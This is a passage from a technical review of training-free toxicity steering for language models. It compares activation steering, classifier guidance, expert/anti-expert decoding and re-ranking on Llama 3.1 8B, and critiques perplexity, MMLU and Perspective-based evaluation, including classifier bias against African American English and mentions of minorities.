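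A large steering vector can push hidden states outside the range that a model's later layers learned to process. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, another Delft thesis, Diaconescu (2026) added a vector at layers 16 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at α = 1.5 and 48,581 at α = 2.0.

Steering several layers at once can easily overshoot. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so the average difference between two groups of texts at layer 22 already includes their difference at layer 16. Adding a separate vector at each of the seven layers therefore applies part of that difference more than once. If all seven vectors were identical, α = 0.6 would move the state 4.2 times as far as the average difference, and α = 2.0 would move it 14 times as far. Fitting the layers in order, as Mean-AcT does, avoids this repetition.

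Small changes also accumulate, because odd words and the altered keys and values of steered tokens affect all the text that follows. At high strength, the model fell into repetitive loops, which Diaconescu attributes to this build-up. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar a text's sentences are to one another, rose from 0.13 to 0.34.

Errors accumulate over longer answers. If steering raises the chance of an odd word from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance that a 20-token continuation contains at least one rises from 2% to 18%. For a 256-token answer, it rises from 23% to 92%. The usual toxicity test uses 20-token continuations, so it would miss much of this damage. In their comparison of seven methods, Diaconescu and colleagues limited the accumulation by applying the vector only during the first 20% of each answer, though they did so because they think the opening largely determines how toxic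 the answer will be.

The last cause is that a direction can represent more than toxicity. Diaconescu computed the vector from answers people had preferred and answers they had rejected, and people prefer answers for many reasons. When a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal, steering made the model hedge and give a more neutral answer than the user wanted. The answer's toxicity score fell from 0.118 to 0.047, but the answer the user had preferred engaged with the argument and scored 0.163.

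Such side effects are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. An operator therefore can't rule out side effects by checking that a toxicity vector points in a different direction from, for example, a helpfulness vector. The paper proposes another method that ranks the likely side effects and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker.

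Vectors can also work less well outside the setting they came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors derived from prompts designed to bring out a particular style. When models summarised texts or wrote emails, the intended traits were significantly weaker. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent. An operator who combines separate vectors for insults, threats and profanity may face the same problems.

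Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. An earlier version (2025) describes two stages of decline once the steering strength exceeds 2 in either direction. First the model invents facts that fit the steered property, especially with sentiment. At higher strengths it repeats words associated with the steering direction. Quality fell fastest with the toxicity vector, but the worst cases came from pushing safety-trained models towards toxicity, so steering away from it may reduce quality less. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

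### The Delft comparison

Diaconescu and colleagues measured alignment, fluency and knowledge for all seven methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their data came from PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from language models on a scale from 0 to 100. For each user, they inferred a sensitivity to each of six Perspective categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The sensitivity to one category is

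s = Σᵣ dᵣτᵣ / Σᵣ dᵣ, with dᵣ = 1 − (rating of answer r) / 100

where τᵣ is the answer's Perspective score in that category. Suppose a user gave a rating of 20 to an answer with an insult score of 0.30, and a rating of 90 to one with a score of 0.05. The weights are 0.8 and 0.1, and the sensitivity to insults is 0.27. With the ratings swapped, it would be 0.08. But a user who had seen only answers with a score of 0.30 would get a sensitivity of 0.30 whatever ratings they gave, so the profile partly reflects what people happened to see.

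The target for each prompt was the answer the user had rated highest. The error was the average absolute difference between the target's six scores and those of the model's answer, so an answer milder than the target also added to the error. The test used 200 prompts, 50 from each of four groups: borderline harmful, sensitive but safe, dependent on context, and benign. Diaconescu and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, which gave 600 answers per method.

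Their activation-steering method combines an average direction for all users with a personal one, and it relies more on the average when a user's ratings provide little evidence. *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026) covers re-ranking, which generates eight answers and picks the one closest to the user's profile. The comparison includes two versions of re-ranking that measure closeness differently. The table gives the average reduction in error, with the standard deviation across seeds.

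| Method | Reduction in error | Fit to each user's own sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt conditioning | 47.4% ± 7.0 | Near chance |
| Activation steering | 34.6% ± 0.9 | More targeted |
| Classifier guidance | 33.6% ± 8.5 | More targeted |
| Re-ranking, categories treated separately | 31.2% ± 3.9 | More targeted |
| Expert and anti-expert prompts | 28.9% ± 5.2 | Near chance |
| Re-ranking, adjusted for correlated categories | 28.5% ± 3.9 | More targeted |
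| Prompt rewriting | 28.4% ± 8.6 | Near chance |

Prompt conditioning, which adds a safety instruction and three examples, had the largest effect but also the lowest MMLU accuracy. Expert and anti-expert prompts kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity. Activation steering and classifier guidance had moderate perplexity. The other six methods reduced error by similar amounts, and their ranking is uncertain because the variation between seeds is often larger than the differences between these methods.

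The last column measures personalisation separately from a general shift towards milder text. For each user and category, Diaconescu and colleagues subtracted the average over all users from both the reduction and the user's sensitivity. They then measured how well the two resulting patterns matched. To estimate the match expected by chance, they repeated the calculation with profiles shuffled between users.

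Subtracting the averages makes a large difference. Without this step, Coroi found a median cosine similarity of 0.845 between the patterns, but shuffled profiles still gave 0.765 because the same few categories dominate most toxic answers. The high similarity is therefore not good evidence of strong personalisation.

Much of the benefit of prompt conditioning also did not depend on personalization. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026) reports that the full prompt reduced error by 51% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the instruction without examples reduced it by 41%. The remaining difference may come from having any examples, whether or not they suit the user.

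### How large the gains are

The percentages are reductions in very small errors. In Coroi's thesis, the average error was 0.0107 before guidance and 0.0085 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median difference in toxicity between a user's accepted and rejected answers was about 0.01, which Coroi considers similar to the random variation between a model's answers. PRISM's participants rated answers mainly for helpfulness, so the dataset contains little information about toxicity preferences.

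Results also depend heavily on the sample of prompts. With the same settings, Coroi's simplest version of classifier guidance reduced error by 7% on one sample of 200 prompts, 22% on another and 31% on a third. The average was 21%, compared with 33.6% in the joint paper. For expert and anti-expert prompts, *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026) reports 12.7%, less than half the joint paper's 28.9%. Diaconescu's thesis reports a 24% reduction for activation steering at the same strength as in the joint paper, but without the personal direction. These experiments used different prompts and settings, so we can't tell from the differences which figure is right.

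Diaconescu and colleagues say their comparison is not a definitive ranking, because the methods differ in implementation and in the access they need, and a user's favourite answer only approximates what that user would accept. The average also hides differences between groups. For example, prompt rewriting moved answers further from the targets of mixed-race users. The researchers call for people to check the inferred profiles directly.

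### What perplexity misses

Repetition can lower perplexity. Suppose a text begins with ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.25, which gives a perplexity of 4. If the model then repeats a phrase for 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text drops to 1.4. Repetitive text can also have very high perplexity if the scoring model assigns it a low probability, so perplexity alone can't identify what went wrong.

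Short, generic answers can also have low perplexity. Trache tested a version that subtracts the anti-expert's logits without adding an expert's. At low and medium strengths, its answers had lower perplexity than unsteered ones, but they were also shorter. Trache suggests they were more predictable rather than better.

Average perplexity can hide failures in individual answers. In Coroi's tests, it rose only from 2.05 to 2.24 at the chosen strength. Above α = 45,000, the average could remain low while individual answers exceeded 110. For example, if 199 answers have a perplexity of 2.2 and one has 110, the average is 2.7. A few extreme values can also make a baseline look bad. Florea measured an average of 42.5 for unsteered Llama (standard deviation 23.9 across samples) and 4.3 with prompt conditioning, and suspects that a few unusual answers account for the high baseline.

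The four theses that report perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B give unsteered values of about 2.1, 3.2, 7.7 and 42.5. Coroi always chose the most probable token, while Trache and Diaconescu sampled at random and allowed answers of different lengths. Perplexities can therefore be compared only within one experiment.

Perplexity also doesn't measure diversity, so a model that gives every user the same polite deflection could score very well. Counting distinct n-grams across several answers to the same prompt would reveal the sameness, while self-BLEU can detect repetition within one answer. Neither measure would detect an invented fact in a fluent summary.

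### What MMLU misses

MMLU usually tests a single token. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Errors therefore can't accumulate from one token to the next, and a model can score well while producing incoherent text, as GPT-2 did under sparse-feature steering.

Some methods barely affect the comparison. A toxicity classifier should rate "A" and "B" as about equally toxic, so classifier guidance lowers the scores of all four letters by nearly the same amount. Coroi's three versions lost four to seven correct answers out of 1,000. The letters should also get similar scores under expert and anti-expert prompts that differ in tone, so the two prompts' effects largely cancel out. Trache measured 70.6% accuracy without steering and 70.2% with both prompts. Using the anti-expert alone lowered accuracy to 68.5%, probably because nothing then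 cancelled the effect of having an extra prompt.

For activation steering, Diaconescu measured MMLU scores of 66.8% without the vector and 67.4% with it at α = 0.6, a difference within the margin of error. Diaconescu did not run MMLU at α = 1.0 or above, so the result does not show how much knowledge the model could still use when its text became incoherent.

MMLU can also exaggerate damage. With Florea's prompt conditioning, Llama's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 29.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 70.4% with the same method. The models lost no knowledge, since their weights were unchanged. Florea thinks the safety examples placed before an unrelated question made Llama less likely to follow the answer format. An operator could avoid this by leaving out the examples when a question is harmless.

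Prompt rewriting damaged the questions and lowered Qwen's accuracy to 42.2%. One question asked which functions the left half of the brain specialises in. The rewriting model turned it into a question about which part of the brain is associated with which functions, and Qwen chose the wrong answer.

Tests of instruction following are closer to ordinary use. On AlpacaEval requests, answers steered at every token lost to unsteered answers more often than they won, but with well-chosen gates they won more often than they lost. Multi-step reasoning needs a separate test, because one mistaken step can spoil all the later ones and a single-letter answer doesn't show the steps. Diaconescu also warns that a model's written reasoning can disrupt or override a steering vector, so a steering strength that suits short answers may not suit a reasoning model.

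### Comparing methods along a curve

Steering strength affects both toxicity and quality, so comparing methods at one strength each can favor a method just because its strength happened to be well chosen. Diaconescu and colleagues report results for two methods at several strengths, all with the same random seed. Reductions are reductions in error, so a negative value means that the error increased.

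| Classifier guidance, α | Reduction | Perplexity | Expert and anti-expert prompts, α | Reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 2.38 | 0.25 | −24.8% | 2.69 |
| 2,500 | 25.3% | 2.38 | 0.50 | −19.5% | 2.73 |
| 5,000 | 27.8% | 2.45 | 0.75 | −22.1% | 2.74 |
| 7,500 | 28.2% | 2.90 | 1.00 | −4.1% | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 33.6% | 2.62 | 1.50 | 4.2% | 2.78 |
| 15,000 | 26.8% | 7.49 | 2.00 | 8.6% | 2.83 |
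| 20,000 | 31.4% | 7.69 | 2.20 | 2.1% | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 30.9% | 11.65 | – | – | – |

With classifier guidance, the reduction in toxicity levels off at around 30% from α = 5,000, but perplexity more than quadruples by α = 30,000. The best result, at α = 10,000, stands out from its neighbours and may be partly luck, so the whole curve gives a better estimate of what an operator can expect.

At equal fluency, with a perplexity of about 2.9, classifier guidance reduced error by 28%, and the expert and anti-expert prompts reduced it by 2%. In the main test, which used one chosen setting for each method, the reductions looked similar, at 33.6% and 28.9%. Diaconescu and colleagues chose α = 2.2 for the expert and anti-expert prompts because it did best on average over several seeds. If those runs included test prompts, the 28.9% figure is too favourable.

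Weak settings of the expert and anti-expert prompts increased the error. Trache found the same and suggests that the signal was too weak to overcome the model's usual tendencies. But a weak signal should leave the error roughly unchanged, so random variation between sampled answers may also have contributed to the increase.

A curve also shows when a low toxicity score comes from broken text. In Diaconescu's thesis, activation steering reduced error by 31% at α = 0.3 and by 24% at α = 0.6, though with 100 prompts only the second reduction was statistically significant. At α = 2.0, perplexity reached 48,581, but the error was still 8% lower than without steering.

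### Reversing the vector

A vector can lower toxicity either because it represents toxicity or because it disrupts the model. Diaconescu argues that the Delft vector is selective because, at α = 0.3, it reduced error by 33% on borderline prompts and 52% on sensitive ones but hardly changed it on benign ones. But the error on benign prompts was already low, about 0.005 compared with 0.035 on borderline prompts, so a vector that dampened toxicity in general could produce the same pattern.

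Reversing the vector is a more direct check. Suppose 20% of a model's texts are toxic, and adding a vector lowers this to 8%. If subtracting the same vector raises the rate to 35%, the direction seems to control toxicity. If subtracting it lowers the rate to 9%, any large enough change to the hidden states may disrupt toxic text, and probably other text too. The sycophancy vector for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat failed this kind of check, since both adding and subtracting it made sycophantic answers slightly less likely.

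In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in ProGen2, a model that generates protein sequences instead of text. They counted a protein as toxic if a classifier predicted that it was a biological toxin. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic proteins. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states should produce more toxins, and projecting it out should produce fewer. When they intervened at all layers, both changes sharply reduced the share of predicted toxins. When they intervened at one layer at a time, only the last layers showed the expected effects.

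Quality measures supported the suspicion that the vector was simply disrupting the model. With either change, the sequences became less like natural proteins, and a structure-prediction program predicted their folding with less confidence. Linear probes could still tell toxic from non-toxic proteins by their hidden states, so those states contained information about toxicity even though this vector did not control it.

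Fernández Burda and colleagues had more success with logits. They subtracted the scores of a copy of the model trained further on toxins, using the same formula as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. This lowered the share of predicted toxins by 8 to 30 percentage points across four groups of animals. Quality stayed close to the original for three groups, but confidence in the folding fell by about 7 points on average for the group that includes snakes and lizards. The same formula had damaged GPT-2's fluency. It probably did less damage here because the toxin model differed less from its base model than an anti-expert trained on web comments does, so the subtraction removed less that was unrelated to toxicity.

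In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared ways of steering five personality traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Adding a vector was the only method that reliably made the traits both stronger and weaker.

The check works best at several strengths, because a vector that controls toxicity at a low strength can still disrupt the model at a high one. A second test is to steer with a random vector of the same length. If that lowers toxicity just as much, the original vector's direction contributes little. A vector that passes both tests may still change topic or style along with toxicity, so an operator also has to read longer answers and check their facts.

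## Whether lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text

A steering method can lower a classifier's toxicity score without making the text less harmful, for example by keeping the model away from subjects that the classifier associates with abuse. Most detoxification studies still treat the score as the amount of toxicity in a text.

### How avoiding a topic lowers the score

Much online abuse targets gay people, Muslims and other minorities, so the words for these groups are more common in toxic training examples than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such examples can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw found in early tests that its Perspective classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

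A steering method that relies on such a classifier penalises these words even in harmless sentences. Suppose the prompt is "He went home to his", and the reward model scores "husband" 0.02 lower than "wife". In reward-augmented decoding with β = 100, this small gap cuts the weight of "husband" relative to "wife" to 14% of its original value.

If steering makes a model stop mentioning a group of people, the change looks like progress when a classifier similar to the one used for steering grades the output. Suppose 100 of a model's texts mention gay people. The classifier flags 30 of them, but human readers find only 10 toxic. If steering replaces all 100 with harmless texts about other subjects, the classifier flags 30 fewer texts and readers find 10 fewer toxic. Neither count measures the loss of 90 harmless texts about gay people.

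Toxicity classifiers also show bias against dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence including a 2019 study, in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) still describes this bias as significant.

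### Steering and grading with similar data

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They call an evaluation circular when the same tool supplies the training labels and grades the result, and they give DExperts as an example. The DExperts helpers actually learned from human votes, but on comments from a Jigsaw dataset. If the annotators consistently misjudged some kind of text, that error could affect both the steering and the grade. GeDi, PPLM and AurA also learned from Jigsaw comments.

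Grading with Detoxify instead of Perspective does not solve the problem, because Detoxify's developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. In Shao and colleagues' rewriting method, Detoxify even helps to choose the training data. The program writes several milder versions of each hateful text and keeps the one with the highest value of

λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

where t is the Detoxify score, s measures similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets their relative weight. Suppose two versions are equally similar to the original, and Detoxify scores them 0.10 and 0.02. The program keeps the second, even if the difference is a Detoxify error. Shao and colleagues then use Detoxify to grade the models they retrained on these texts, which may favour their method over competitors that never used Detoxify.

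Circularity makes the size of an improvement uncertain, but the improvement may still be real. Human raters also judged DExperts' text less toxic than unsteered GPT-2's, though by a much smaller margin than in Perspective's scores.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how well automatic scores match human judgement once toxicity is low. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried three methods, separately and together. The first removed documents from the training data if their Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold, which was 0.05 at its strictest. The second generated up to four continuations and returned the first that another classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none passed. The third was PPLM, the only one that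 steers the model during generation.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model version. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all versions (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, they also rated the detoxified models' text as less toxic, so the lower toxicity scores reflected a real improvement.

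After strong detoxification, annotators considered most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned minorities. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unmodified model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 texts as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

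Some of this divergence would occur even with an unbiased classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's texts are toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 1%, false alarms make up 71% of the flagged texts. Further reductions in the score then come mostly from removing harmless texts, and the classifier's bias determines which ones are removed. Welbl and colleagues similarly doubt that reducing scores that are already very low would make people find the text less toxic.

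Their data give less reason to distrust PPLM's lower toxicity scores. Across all rated texts, the rank correlation between human and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the unmodified model, 0.59 with PPLM alone, and 0.30 with the strictest training filter. Agreement therefore fell mainly with the filters, which also reduced toxicity much more than PPLM did.

### Text about and by marginalised groups

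Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted existing text about different groups, using loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

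Filtering also affected tweets in African American English more than tweets in White-aligned English, these studies' term for the comparison dialect. The unmodified model already predicted the African American English tweets less well, with a loss of 5.53 (a perplexity of about 250), compared with 4.77 (about 120) for the White-aligned English tweets.

The dialect gap in toxicity, by contrast, appeared only in the automatic scores. When the models continued tweets, the unmodified model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after African American English and 0.59 after White-aligned English, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 under the strictest training filter. Human ratings of 100 continuations per model and dialect showed no clear difference between dialects, averaging 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards.

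These losses come from changing the training data, so they do not show the effects of steering. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested steering directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten outputs. All four used the same Jigsaw comments as training data.

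They first measured the perplexity of non-toxic tweets. One set was in African American English, and another contained versions of them in White-aligned English, so the two differed in dialect but hardly in meaning. A third contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

Stronger steering widened the gap. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. A ratio this large is weak evidence of how the model writes, because perplexity rises sharply when steering gives almost no probability to words that a tweet contains.

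Xu and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare 30-token continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2. They used 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English, with three raters per comparison. All four methods made the text less toxic, but all four changed the subject more often after prompts in African American English. Raters judged GeDi's text better than GPT-2's at staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones. In one pair of prompts about a man disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the White-aligned version with a readable clause and the African American English version with gibberish.

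Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities by name, so the methods steer away from both the dialect and mentions of minorities. Another cause is that the methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch lowered quality in general, and it may have lowered quality more for a dialect that is rare in the comments.

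They expect other methods that learn from such labels to show the same bias. Steering vectors could pick up this bias even from paired examples. If a program rewrites toxic sentences in African American English as polite sentences in standard English, the average difference between the two versions points away from the dialect as well as from toxicity.

### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models from 2021 or earlier, and no one appears to have directly replicated either with current steering methods on a model such as Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), the closest recent work, examines biases against African American language in reward models, which several newer decoders use in place of a toxicity classifier.

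Steering can also reduce dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested a steering method built to do this on six models. The method did better than prompting and fine-tuning on every measure of bias, and largely preserved fluency in standard English. One measure, based on the probabilities the models assign, fell by 7% to 21%. Changing hidden states therefore does not have to disadvantage a dialect, and the examples used to find the direction matter a great deal. But the method was not designed to reduce toxicity, so the paper does not show whether one vector could reduce both toxicity and dialect bias.

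Safety training may not widen dialect gaps either. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African American English. The uncensored version's explanations scored 11% higher on a readability formula, which the paper interprets as a stronger tendency to simplify answers for these users. Accuracy differed by only 1%. The comparison concerns how simply the models explain their answers, so it does not contradict the findings about perplexity.

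Current models have trouble with African-American Vernacular English even without steering. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 can use the dialect's main features but often misjudge how frequently and in what contexts speakers use them. A detoxification study therefore has to compare the steered model with the unsteered model on each dialect separately, as Xu and colleagues did.

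### Perspective scores change over time

Even with an unbiased classifier, researchers could compare scores across studies only if the classifier stayed the same. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, when its published scores were more than two years old. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (49% in the paper's text).

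Many of the old labels were wrong. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new version also caught some disguised or compound swear words that the old one had missed. It was probably a better classifier, but its scores were not comparable with earlier ones.

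The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models at different times over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, 24 models changed places on the main toxicity measure, and one moved from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring the same text from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, lowered its average maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236. Researchers who compared their new scores with UDDIA's published figure would have overestimated their progress.

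Researchers make a less obvious error when they score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Almost half of the prompts labeled "toxic" no longer count as toxic under the newer version of the scoring tool, and these milder prompts make the models look safer than they are. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their generated texts with the scoring date and, when comparing texts, to rescore them all at the same time.

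### After Perspective

Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible. The service still runs as of October 2026, but Jigsaw will close it after December 31. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserve a reference for old results but can't be used to score new text.

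The alternatives have problems of their own:

- Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written definition of harmful content as part of their input, so results depend on who writes it.

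Many researchers now ask a general language model to judge toxicity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared several detectors with human labels on 766 posts and chose GPT-5.4-mini, which reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa is more informative than simple agreement when toxicity is rare. People had marked only 112 of the posts as toxic, so a detector that called every post harmless would have agreed with them 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) replaced Perspective with an OpenAI model because Perspective scores how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The OpenAI model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings.

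Language-model judges still need checking. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on sentiment and toxicity. The ratings differed significantly from human ratings in 67% of them, but Detoxify and Perspective underestimated the human toxicity ratings much more than the language models did. More detailed prompts made the toxicity ratings more reliable, so a study should publish the judge's exact instructions.

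### Longer answers and chat models

The usual test has a base model continue a text for 20 tokens, whereas people mostly use chat models that write whole answers. Welbl and colleagues note that 20 tokens may be too few to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave an accidental swear word at the end. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and removed incomplete sentences, the methods had broadly similar effects, and human and automatic ratings tended to agree better on longer texts. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, or roughly 80 to 100 words, so an insult later in a long answer wouldn't affect the score.

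Instruction training has not eliminated toxic output. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested four instruction-trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hostile statements about social groups. Perspective rated 34% to 40% of the responses as toxic. The prompts were a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They may also be too high or too low, since Perspective tends to flag harmless mentions of minorities and to miss implicit hate.

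Chat models may also be easier to steer because they detect toxicity better. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B classify ToxiGen sentences, the base version wrongly labelled 53% of the harmless ones toxic, compared with 1% for the instruction-trained version. This fits Ko and colleagues' suggestion that instruction training makes hidden states more informative about toxicity, although correct answers don't show that a simple boundary in the hidden states would classify the sentences as well.

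A method that works well on one model may not work well on another. *UniDetox* found that the effects of DExperts and LM-Steer varied considerably between base models. Operators therefore need to test a method on the model they plan to use, with answers of normal length.

### Other languages and implicit insults

Almost all the steering experiments use English, and the classifiers are less reliable in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With such a classifier, a model that generates Hindi text could look safe without any steering. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so its scores can be too high as well as too low.

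Language-model judges narrow the gap but don't close it. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of languages used in Singapore, GPT-4o-mini classified hateful text with 98.7% accuracy in English, 98.5% in Chinese and 93.3% in Tamil, so its error rate was about five times as high in Tamil as in English. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared a specialised toxicity classifier with language-model judges in nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which the classifier matched human ratings better than all the judges did, and it correlated poorly with human ratings in the other languages.

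Implicit insults are hard both to steer away from and to grade. A sentence such as "People like you belong in a zoo" has no offensive word to penalise, and whether it is an insult depends on who says it to whom. Perspective scores the text without that context. If steering replaces a slur with an insinuation that means the same thing, the score falls even though the remark may hurt its target just as much.

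In Shao and colleagues' test on ToxiGen, DExperts lowered toxicity as scored by the Detoxify classifier. Some of the reduction may have come from the continuations using fewer explicit words, or from insults becoming too indirect for Detoxify to detect. Human ratings of the same texts could show whether they had actually become less hostile.

Training examples also need to include implicit hostility. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the sentence pairs in ParaDetox, the share of toxic responses on ToxiGen fell from 39.5% to 27.8%. It fell to 20.0% when they instead used the model's own rewrites of responses to ToxiGen prompts, though this second set had the advantage of resembling the test. These results come from fine-tuning, but a steering vector built only from openly abusive examples could also miss implicitly hostile text.

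### Better ways to judge the results

Human evaluation does not depend directly on a classifier, but it is slow and can harm the raters. In a survey by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of annotators said the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. The annotators were also unsure how to rate sarcasm, quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study which found that annotators' prejudices affected their ratings. Those with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to overlook hostility towards Black people and to mistake African American English for abuse. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), which compares detoxified rewrites by human preference, warns that its human judgements may contain demographic and cultural biases.

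Using several toxicity classifiers can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one. When Beniwal and Singh edited attention weights, toxicity fell according to one of their two classifiers but not the other. Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence if they were trained on the same comments, so pairing Detoxify with Perspective is a weaker check than pairing either with human raters. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else well-calibrated classifiers with published weights and fixed versions.

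People also disagree about what is offensive, a problem that user-specific targets try to address. Trache, Coroi and Diaconescu each steered a model towards the toxicity levels of answers that individual users had preferred, instead of towards zero. A target can therefore be higher than the model's usual toxicity level. Anyone who can steer a model can also make its text more toxic by reversing a vector or swapping the expert and anti-expert.

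If the classifier also defines a user's personal target, its errors carry over into that target. In Welbl and colleagues' data, tweets in African American English averaged a Perspective score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in White-aligned English. If a user's favourite answer is a friendly one in African American English that scores 0.36, the program would count an insulting answer with the same score as a perfect match. In the Delft study, prompt rewriting moved answers further from mixed-race users' targets, but only those users could say whether the answers had become worse for them.
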